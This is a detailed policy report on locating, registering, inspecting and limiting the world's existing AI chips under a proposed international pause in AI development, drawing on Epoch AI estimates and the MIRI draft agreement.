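# Consolidating, monitoring and retiring existing AI chips during a pause in AI development

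## The world's stock of AI chips and why a pause leaves it a problem

An AI chip is a processor built for or suited to the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own chips. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). AI companies use large numbers of them to do research, train models and run the trained models for customers.

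If governments agreed to pause the development of more capable AI, many millions of AI chips would remain, and whoever held them could resume large training runs if the pause broke down or ended. Proposals for dealing with these chips range from gathering them in inspected data centers, to sealing them, to buying and destroying them. The problem is most pressing where governments have also halted the production of new chips or track every new one, because the chips already delivered are then the main supply for anyone who wants to cheat.

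### Chips, training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets or changes these numbers. Inference uses a finished model without changing them, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can do both, so a government that took away chips to prevent training would also take away the AI services people already use.

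A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model. Developers therefore link thousands of them into a cluster, with cables and switches (the interconnect) carrying intermediate results from chip to chip. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. Four factors give the total:

*FLOP in a run = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilization × seconds of training*

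Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they lose time waiting for data, for other chips and for repairs. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, a thousand H100s perform about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day and reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The largest training run on public record, for xAI's model Grok 4, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the industry. At the same utilization, a hundred thousand H100s would need nearly five months to complete that run.

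More of one factor can make up for less of another. Doubling the number of chips halves the time needed, provided the interconnect is fast enough. Lower-precision number formats also help, since a chip's peak speed usually doubles when each number uses half as many bits.

### How large the stock is

Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing capacity. Epoch AI uses H100-equivalents instead. It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Actual performance can differ from these rated speeds. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for one demanding kind of inference had grown 4.6-fold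 while rated computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the data to January 8, 2026. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, and the buildings that house them would roughly double that. Epoch AI's newer *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Inspectors in a pause would have to account for every chip sold, including those not yet running, because a stored chip can be used as soon as someone installs it and until then draws no power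 that might reveal it.

Epoch AI bases these figures mostly on company revenues and estimated prices, and the top of each range is typically twice the bottom. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided one decent outside check when he said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation (the H100 and its successor, the H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China. The revenue model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These estimates are close enough to rely on for a pause, where an error of 15 percent would change very little.

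The growth rate of the stock matters more than its exact size. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) calculates that total capacity has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that quarterly sales, measured in computing power, have grown somewhat more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock grew between two- and threefold in 2026, the range Epoch AI thought likely in May, extrapolation suggests that buyers will have taken delivery of something like 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

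The amount of computing power to find and supervise depends largely on when a pause starts, since a year's delay can as much as triple it. Wear would remove little of this stock early in a pause, because chips last perhaps three to six years and much of the stock is new. When the total triples in a year, two thirds of it is less than a year old.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, most of it in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

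The owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train on and rent it from cloud companies, while the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta share their parents' chips with advertising, search and, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what the five leading developers had at their disposal in December 2025:

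| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million chips then running. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems such as the one that orders an Instagram feed, image and biology models, and many cloud customers. A pause that bound only the famous laboratories would therefore leave out most of the world's AI chips. But a government that wanted to reach most of the stock could start with five American companies.

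The distribution between countries is even more lopsided. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18 percent, because its chips are weaker. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, not including what they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) calculates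 that this is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Smuggling makes the estimate of China's stock less certain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as likely evidence of smuggled chips. At $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 H100s. That is a small correction when comparing national stocks, but it is a serious quantity for a pause, because 100,000 H100s in one well-run cluster could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in under five months.

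The imbalance also gives the two governments different fears. The United States would have to lock up about seven times as much computing power as China, and would presumably resent doing so. But if the pause collapsed with every chip intact, the United States would immediately regain its sevenfold advantage. China therefore has reason to ask for measures that are hard to reverse, which the United States has reason to refuse.

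### Overhang, and the two ways to spend it

Overhang is unused potential that builds up during a pause and that someone could exploit quickly afterwards. Part of it is physical, in chips that stand idle or do only permitted work. The rest is knowledge, since researchers may keep finding training methods that get more capability out of the same number of operations. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying physical computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite a historical efficiency gain of about threefold a year. If that continued for two years, then even with no new chips, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start.

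A party can exploit the overhang by breaking the rules during the pause, either secretly or openly. The other parties must notice and respond within the breakout time, which is the interval between the decision to break the rules and the completion of a frontier training run, meaning one that produces a model at least as capable as any built so far. The violator would need only a small fraction of the stock. One percent of the chips running at the end of 2025 is 160,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about three months at 40 percent utilization.

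The overhang also matters if the pause ends, which may happen because the parties decide it has achieved its purpose or because they fall out. The whole stock of chips would then come back into use at about the same time, rather than a small fraction of it, and inspectors would have no violation to detect. At the same utilization, 16 million H100-equivalents perform about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP a day, slightly more than the entire Grok 4 training run. No developer could join all the chips into one cluster, and many of them would go back to serving customers. Even so, several developers could start training runs larger than any before the pause, using every improvement in methods made during it.

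A measure can work well against cheating during a pause but do nothing to slow a general restart of AI development. Inspectors who monitor what each chip is doing make secret training harder, but they don't slow anyone down once governments lift the ban. Verifiably destroying a chip prevents its use in both cases, but it also rules out all the harmless work the chip could have done.

### The MIRI draft agreement

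A November 2025 draft by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, is the most detailed proposal for a pause that deals with existing chips. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build it safely, and they think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states, and each of the two would hold a veto over its decisions. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report the code and data beforehand and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that predate the agreement would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. Members would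 also restrict research into better algorithms and bring clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities.

Scher and colleagues set these limits low as a precaution, arguing that nobody can tell before training how capable a model will be. Two openly available models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and both would have been illegal. Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit. Such a low limit is harder to enforce, because a thousand H100s can reach it in a month, and that is only one part in 16,000 of the stock running at the end of 2025.

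The draft does not require anyone to give up chips. It acknowledges that a state that decided to defy the agreement could quickly start using its existing chips for training, whereas if the world had dismantled both the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, leaving others ample time to intervene. The draft still lets states keep their chips, to preserve the benefits of existing AI and make the agreement easier to accept, and is "optimistic" that strong verification, with the will to enforce it, would be enough.

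That may be right about cheating, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of the pause ending. The paper lists conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in AI safety research and a globally monitored project to continue development. Under those conditions, a large stock of working chips might do no harm. But the paper also acknowledges that the agreement could fail early, and that leaders who feared a secret project elsewhere might consider abandoning it and building superintelligence themselves. In that case, the chips would be ready to use before the safety research was done.

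### Where the politics stood

In December 2026 a pause on these terms was still only a proposal. A slowdown had gained support in September, when leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slowing or "pacing" frontier development, and nearly 1,400 employees of such companies signed a statement asking for the tools to do it. President Trump indicated that he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry spoke of fearmongering. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think Beijing could change its mind if Chinese companies begin to see dangerous behavior in their own models. The steps they set out are an agreed standard for a slower pace, a way to check that companies follow it, and government backing. None of these is a rule for chips already installed, and they do not say whether any government has adopted such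 a rule. Scher and colleagues had written in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and they offered a staged version that would begin with transparency and confidence-building between states.

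## Finding the chips and gathering them into declared data centers

Governments cannot supervise, seal or destroy AI chips until they know where the chips are. Article V of the MIRI draft gives each member country 120 days to find every covered chip cluster (any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents) on its territory and move it into a data center that the other members know about and can inspect. Scher and colleagues consider gathering the chips the only feasible option at present, short of destroying them. The security features on current chips are too weak for reliable remote supervision. Better ones might take two to five years to develop, and fitting them to chips already in use could take another year or two. Gathering the chips also makes them easier to watch and to disable if a government breaks the agreement.

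### From sales records to a register

The search starts with a law requiring every company, university or individual with a covered cluster to declare it to the national authorities. The authorities would then compare these declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If a company bought 2,000 chips and declared 1,200, investigators could ask it about the other 800. They could also interview the technicians who build and cool data centers, inspect suspicious buildings, run sting operations against black-market dealers, and offer owners money or cheap electricity to bring their chips in. Foreign inspectors would see less, perhaps only samples of the sales records.

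Within the same 120 days, each government would submit a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, and would then update it at least every 90 days. For every covered cluster, the register would list the location, the type and quantity of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the interconnects between them. Inspectors could use the serial numbers to check individual chips and not just a total, and the interconnects to work out how large a training run the chips could do together.

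Before anyone moved chips, within a country or across a border, the government would have to give 14 days' notice and the technical body would have to approve the move. Inspectors could watch it and demand chain-of-custody records showing who held the chips at each point on the way. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could write off working chips as scrap.

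Governments have exchanged lists like this before. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave each other inventories of their capital ships, listing each ship's tonnage. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their weapons in a classified side agreement. Private owners in some industries are also used to registering. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the registration of chip makers and buyers with American rules for drugs such as Xanax and Adderall, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and accept inspections.

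### Which chips would move

Most of the computing power would stay where it is. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could become a declared facility if its operator installed the required security and monitoring equipment. Its private owners would keep the building and the chips and could go on using them for permitted work.

Clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move, because inspectors could not watch thousands of scattered server rooms. A university with 200 chips would ship them to a larger facility, still own them, and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues consider this a small imposition, since cloud customers already work this way. Mid-sized clusters could stay where they are if their operators can secure the building. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled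 international flights. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to merge them further.

In the United States, the legal basis might be eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. A more practical obstacle is that the receiving data centers need spare space, power and cooling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have to build more capacity first, which seems unlikely to happen in 120 days. Some chips would probably spend months in guarded storage, where their owners could not use them.

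### A timetable that starts with the largest sites

Appendix D of the draft sets out a phased schedule that starts with the largest sites, because they hold most of the chips and could carry out forbidden training soonest. The table shows how long a cluster of each size would need to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. It assumes 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, so the times are shorter than the 16-bit figures given earlier.

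| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden training run. The largest sites could finish one within hours of the agreement taking effect, so Scher and colleagues want governments to locate every domestic cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents before then. On the first day, national officials and foreign inspectors would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips.

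This schedule contradicts Article V, which allows 120 days for everything. Two years seems more realistic for the smallest clusters. But the schedule makes sense only if each cluster trains alone. If ten clusters of 100 chips trained one model together and lost little time exchanging data, they would need about 12 days instead of the 117 that one cluster would need alone.

Scher and colleagues also concede that a slower schedule gives a dishonest government more time to hide chips. To address this, Appendix D would require owners to report every covered cluster on the first day, even if inspectors reach the small ones much later. Those priorities seem right to me, or at least hard to improve on with a limited number of inspectors.

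### Why tracking only new chips would not be enough

AI chips are much easier to track as they leave the factory than to find once buyers have them, because only a handful of companies make them. If the stock keeps growing two- or threefold a year, today's chips will soon be a small part of the total. The effort of finding existing chips therefore needs a justification.

Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s can do the same training whether it is 0.5 percent of a total of 20 million or 0.05 percent of 200 million. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the same point about a world where most chips remain easy to track.

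Scher and colleagues also reject voluntary registration. Some owners would refuse, and even if all of them complied, the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

Factory tracking makes the search easier in one respect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that if no new chips can leak out, inspectors have to find the hidden stock only once. That stock would be largest on the first day of the pause and would shrink slowly as chips wore out.

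### How small a site can inspectors find?

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is very hard to hide. It draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and the transmission lines for that much power are visible in ordinary satellite images. The cooling equipment is visible too, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* identifies it as the feature that makes large data centers discoverable. Epoch AI cannot compel anyone to answer questions and works mostly from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Even so, by September 2026 its *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power at just 86 sites. Part of the missing 56 percent is in smaller data centers. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that many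 data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably still find a site with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. The best evidence for this comes from Koopmanschap and Barten. A data center of that size fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. They also cite a test of Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their threshold rests on this one analysis. The test also involved recognizing data centers in pictures, which is easier than searching a whole country for one.

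The outward signs fade quickly as sites get smaller. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, a site can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or a supermarket. With 100, it fits in a 12-meter container with air-conditioning units like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Scher and colleagues had reached a similar view from less evidence, calling detection "unclear" at 1,000 chips and saying it might become quite difficult below 100.

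#### Electricity records

Scher and colleagues listed electricity monitoring as useful only for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Koopmanschap and Barten were also pessimistic about small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses each use as much power as 100 AI chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives reason to be more hopeful, at least where the electricity company cooperates.

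Parshall calculates that 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly 20 times as much as an average American household. That rules out almost all homes. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, but most of them use much less at night than during the day, while chips in a training run draw power around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six drew power nearly as steadily. A cluster on its own meter would therefore stand out, and inspectors could visit the few ordinary businesses that looked similar.

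In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at what Parshall estimates were up to 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and traced the difference. It cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This is encouraging for chip inspectors because each site used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. But the comparison finds only unmetered power, so it would not reveal a cluster whose owner paid the bill.

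Electricity meters cannot reveal a small cluster at a site that uses far more power, so Parshall also calculates how many random inspections it would take to find one. Training with 10^26 FLOP over two years would take about 130 clusters of 16 chips, and about 235,000 American sites are large enough to contain one. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster within the two years. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

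Smaller training runs are harder to catch because they need fewer clusters. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 clusters, and catching it would take about 24,000 visits a year. Parshall's figures stop there, but extending the calculation to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, where two clusters would be enough, gives about 90,000 visits a year. Random inspection could therefore expose a secret attempt at a frontier model, but it is a poor way to enforce the draft's limit.

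All of this assumes that inspectors can trust the meters. An American agency looking for a private violator in Ohio usually can, but an American inspector may not be able to trust data from a Chinese state utility. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes watching off-grid generators too, but this would rely more on satellites and spies than on electricity companies.

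### Who would hold the chips

Under the MIRI draft, each country would keep the chips on its own territory and the others would inspect them. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, also relies on joint American and Chinese regulation. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited sites. If that figure refers to computing power, the remaining 1.5 percent of a stock of 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents is 600,000 to 900,000, at least about as many as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

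A government that holds its own chips can expel the inspectors and restart them. One way around this is to move the chips to another country. *5 Plan A Scenarios* describes a version of Plan A that would centralize computing power in particular countries outside the deal, under military watch, and raises the question of whether this is plausible. I doubt it is for chips already installed, because the stock running at the end of 2025 needs roughly 20 gigawatts, including power for the buildings, and few countries have that much spare electricity. The idea suits new chips better, since they need new data centers anyway.

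An international organization could also hold most of the world's frontier computing power itself. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partial version of this. An international agency would check national rules and audit data centers, and a separate Secure Chips Agreement would give each advanced chip a unique number in a shared registry, with chain-of-custody checks and random audits. The United States and its allies would also gradually move frontier training into a joint project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models a similar project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organization, and would have its members ban frontier training everywhere else.

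Both plans begin with the United States and friendly countries, leaving out the country whose chips most worry Washington. Both are also designed to let AI development continue under control. Belfield's plan rewards members mainly with access to the newest chips, but there would be no new chips to offer if a pause stopped production. Shared ownership might still make a restart harder, because no single government could legally order one. But the chips would have to be in some country, whose police and army could seize them.

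National custody with foreign inspectors is the most likely arrangement, if only because so many of the chips are already in large American data centers that nobody wants to move. It would not cover chips that a government or company has left off the register.

### Chips that nobody declared

Parshall distinguishes correctness (declared items are used as stated) from completeness (nothing is missing from the declaration). Arms control has a decent record on correctness. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Completeness is harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be the first part of a chip agreement to fail as the forbidden quantity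 of computation gets smaller.

Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents) to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, and give a rough upper bound on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. The bound is loose because a million H100s in one place would draw more than a gigawatt and be impossible to miss, and many of the unknown owners are presumably ordinary businesses that would report their chips if the law required it. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. It matters a great deal how small a site intelligence agencies can detect, because the larger site could repeat the Grok 4 training run in under five months, as noted earlier, while the smaller would need about four years.

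#### Smuggled chips

Sales records are least useful for finding smuggled chips, because they identify only the buyer who passed the chips on. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. Barnett warns that such chips may not show up in either supply-chain records or financial intelligence.

The Chinese government may still be able to find the smuggled chips. The smugglers broke American export rules, and Beijing could order the current owners to declare their chips, promising not to punish them. It would be harder for Washington to know whether the resulting list was complete. Washington could compare the list with its own estimates of smuggling, but those estimates span a tenfold range, so a dishonest government could leave out many chips without being caught.

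#### Military data centers

A government may refuse to let foreign inspectors into a military data center for reasons unrelated to AI training. Barnett thinks this could prevent a country from proving that it had declared everything, even if it had. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this could change as governments came to see what superintelligence would mean for them.

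Inspectors can learn something about closed sites from outside. Defense One (2021) reported that analysts had followed construction of an underground centrifuge hall at Natanz in Iran by tracking the workers around it, and estimated that the hall was 18 to 24 months from completion. But watching construction does not reveal what a hall is for. At sites that admit inspectors, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a building against its design plans, to make sure a declared data center has no undeclared rooms with more chips.

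Insiders are probably the best source on state projects. A large secret data center needs researchers, electricians and cooling technicians, any of whom might talk. The MIRI draft would have members protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families, and Scher and colleagues rate such programs as very useful for foreign verification at every cluster size. The nuclear record offers some support for them. The IAEA drew on member states' intelligence about Iran's undeclared enrichment. It also drew on such intelligence when it demanded a special inspection in North Korea over undeclared plutonium, but North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

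#### How many inspections, and who can refuse them

The 1963 dispute over a nuclear test ban shows how an agreement can fail over inspections. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could live with, not technical calculations. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement could make the same compromise by exempting small clusters or military sites. Exempting military sites would be much worse, because they can be large.

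The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which are visits to undeclared sites based on credible information about a violation. The host government would have to grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from other countries could watch the site and search anyone leaving it. Inspectors would need good leads for these visits to be of much use. If 130 small clusters were spread among Parshall's 235,000 American sites, 20 random visits would have about a 1 percent chance of finding one.

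The draft's model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives every member the right to request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. No government had used this right by 2025, so nobody knows how well it works when the target is a major power. The MIRI draft weakens the right by requiring its own Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China both sit on that council, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other side would learn something from the refusal, but not whether the building held any chips. I think the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is the better one to copy, though the United States or China might then refuse to sign, and the agreement needs both.

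## Limits on cluster size and on the links between chips

The 16-chip threshold for registering clusters also limits how much computing power anyone may run without supervision. In declared data centers, governments could also slow the links between chips, so that the chips can still run models for customers but can't train a large model together. This is possible because training moves far more data between chips than inference does.

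### Why training needs fast links

In the simplest kind of large training run, developers put a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and give each group different text to learn from. For each batch of text, every group calculates a number for each parameter, called a gradient, that indicates how the parameter should change. The groups then average their gradients and update all the copies in the same way before starting the next batch.

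A model with a trillion parameters has a trillion gradients. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they total 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits. A link that carries 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) needs about 640 seconds to send them. At 400 Gbit/s, a common speed inside AI data centers, sending them takes 40 seconds. Real clusters are much faster because they use many links at once. If 128 chips share the load, each with its own 400 Gbit/s link, sending the gradients takes about a third of a second.

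An answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes of text, which the 25 Gbit/s link carries in about a millionth of a second. Inference does need fast links within a group of chips, because the largest models don't fit on one chip. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But the groups don't need to exchange data with each other, since each can serve its own customers.

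*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates the difference using Meta's published data on the same model. Meta trained it mostly on groups of 128 H100s, which finished a batch about every 6.2 seconds. To keep up that pace, each group would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. The same group serving customers would take in at most about 85 kilobytes of text a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. The inference figure is rough because it scales up a test on 16 chips, but even if it were ten times too low, training would still need about 150,000 times the data rate.

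Developers can also split a model's layers among groups of chips, with each group passing intermediate results to the next. This moves less data than exchanging gradients, but still at least a thousand times as much as inference does.

### The 16-chip limit outside monitored sites

Scher and colleagues' full definition of a covered chip cluster includes any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s perform 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore a covered cluster even if no cable connects them, but two are not, because they only equal the limit. A single GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia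 system with 72 Blackwell chips, exceeds it.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. The memory limit matters for chips that have a lot of memory relative to their speed. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would not fit into 1,280 gigabytes, even without its gradients. Training methods that need less communication weaken caps on cluster size and link speed, and the memory limit is meant to prevent illicit training across several small sites.

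The number 16 comes from the draft's training limits. Scher and colleagues again assume 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's speed, and 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second:

*10^22 FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days*

*10^24 FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second) ≈ 63.2 million seconds ≈ 2 years*

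Someone with 16 undeclared chips would therefore need about a week to reach the level at which the draft requires approval, two years to reach the level it forbids, and a thousand years to repeat the Grok 4 run.

The 16-chip cap does less to enforce another of the draft's limits, the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of older models, which 16 chips can reach in 73 days. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using models whose parameters are already public, but think it is feasible to prevent large modifications to them. The cap prevents only modifications well above the limit. Sixteen chips could exceed the limit modestly in a few months, and inspectors would have to learn of the violation some other way.

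Owners of small sets of chips could not pool them or network them into a covered cluster, or move them between sites to evade monitoring. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues do not propose registering every chip, because they expect few to remain outside the registered clusters.

An earlier American rule, in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, was far more lenient. It required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Reaching the first threshold took about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. The order required only reporting, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It is a precedent for writing a cluster test into government rules, but nobody tested whether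 companies would report accurately if they had a reason to lie.

### Is 16 chips too strict?

One objection is that the cap is far lower than it needs to be. At 16-bit speed and 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take about 1,980 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest known training run, and runs of that size have not caused a catastrophe. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, a cap of 64 H100s would keep every unmonitored cluster about 50 years away from a frontier model.

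The difference between 1,980 years and the draft's two years comes from two assumptions. The draft limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, 500 times less than Grok 4's, and its calculation uses 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers. Developers already train with 8-bit numbers, so the second assumption is hard to dispute and the disagreement is about the training limit. Under the draft's assumptions, 64 chips would reach that limit in six months, so anyone who accepts it also needs a cap fairly close to 16 chips. Those who think the limit is too cautious can reasonably ask for a higher cap.

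The tenfold allowance for better algorithms is also small for 50 years. At the historical rate of about threefold a year, algorithmic progress would exceed it in a little over two years. The objection holds only if the pause also stops most research into more efficient training, as the draft is meant to do.

Scher and colleagues also chose 16 for practical reasons. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few individuals own one, and a few old gaming consoles would not exceed the limit. They think the training that such a set can do in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk. A lower cap would be safer but harder to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find.

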